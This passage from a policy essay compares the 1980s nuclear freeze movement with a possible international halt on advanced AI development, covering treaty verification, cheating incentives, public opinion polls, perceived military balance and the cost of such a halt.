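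Gorbachev can't explain the 1984 speech, because he didn't become Soviet leader until March 1985. He explains the treaty much better, since the Soviet position on inspections and on missiles in Europe changed under him, while Reagan was already willing to talk. So the movement probably affected when Reagan offered to negotiate, and how he talked about it, more than what the two countries signed. This judgment rests on a single case in which the public mood, the military balance and the Soviet leadership all changed within about five years.

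### How well the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear agreements of the 1970s mainly limited launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, rather than warheads, because satellites could see launchers. Lowenthal and Freedman thought a freeze on deployment and on full missile tests would be fairly easy to monitor, but a freeze on production would be hard to monitor. AI data centres are a little like launchers because they are large and difficult to hide, but the training inside them is more like production because it is harder to observe.

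Nuclear cheating was less frightening than AI cheating might be, for two reasons. First, a country could secretly test parts of a missile, but it couldn't fully rely on a missile it had never flown, whereas a company can train and test an AI model in the same building. Second, small violations mattered less. The 1979 treaty set a ceiling of 2,250 launchers, so hiding 50 extra would have added about 2 percent to a country's force, while one hidden training run might produce the system that an AI agreement was supposed to prevent.

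By 1982 Americans had known for 37 years what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Eight in ten wrongly believed that US policy was to use nuclear weapons only if an enemy used them first, but nine in ten agreed on how a nuclear war would end. There is no such consensus about AI, so opinion on an AI treaty should be easier to move in either direction. In the 1980s almost everyone feared nuclear war, yet most people still wouldn't accept a Soviet advantage, which suggests a limit to what campaigners can gain by spreading fear of AI.

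Supporters of an immediate freeze said the two arsenals were roughly equal, while Reagan said the Soviets were ahead. Both could cite figures, since the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, and the Soviet Union had more launchers and could carry heavier payloads. A freeze would have preserved each side's advantages, and a side that thinks it is behind tends to object to that. In 1964 the Soviets turned down an American proposal for a partial freeze, saying that it would lock them into inferiority, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*.

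China could say the same about a halt to AI development while American companies lead. Many Americans might also object because they think China is ahead. A president who argued that a halt would protect an American lead would first have to persuade them that America is ahead.

A nuclear freeze would have saved taxpayers money. It would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion that Reagan requested for long-range nuclear forces in 1983, and few people would have felt the loss of the missiles. A halt to more powerful AI would cost private companies a great deal and could delay new medicines. On cost, then, the freeze polls are probably too optimistic a guide to support for an AI agreement.

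The Soviet press praised the freeze movement, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed a freeze in May 1982. Reagan's officials complained that Moscow could appeal to American voters while nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government. Chinese state media, by contrast, have attacked the American company heads who want to slow AI development, which gives critics of those executives less reason to accuse them of helping Beijing.

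Americans in 1982 mostly feared Soviet missiles. American missiles endangered them mainly by provoking the Soviets or accidentally starting a war, so they had little to gain if only their own country stopped building missiles. This probably explains much of the gap between the 72 percent who supported a joint freeze and the 22 percent who supported a unilateral one. People who fear an AI that nobody controls would gain something if American laboratories stopped, whatever China did, so a larger share of them might support a unilateral halt. But people who mainly fear what the Chinese government would do with AI would gain little from one, much like Americans in 1982.
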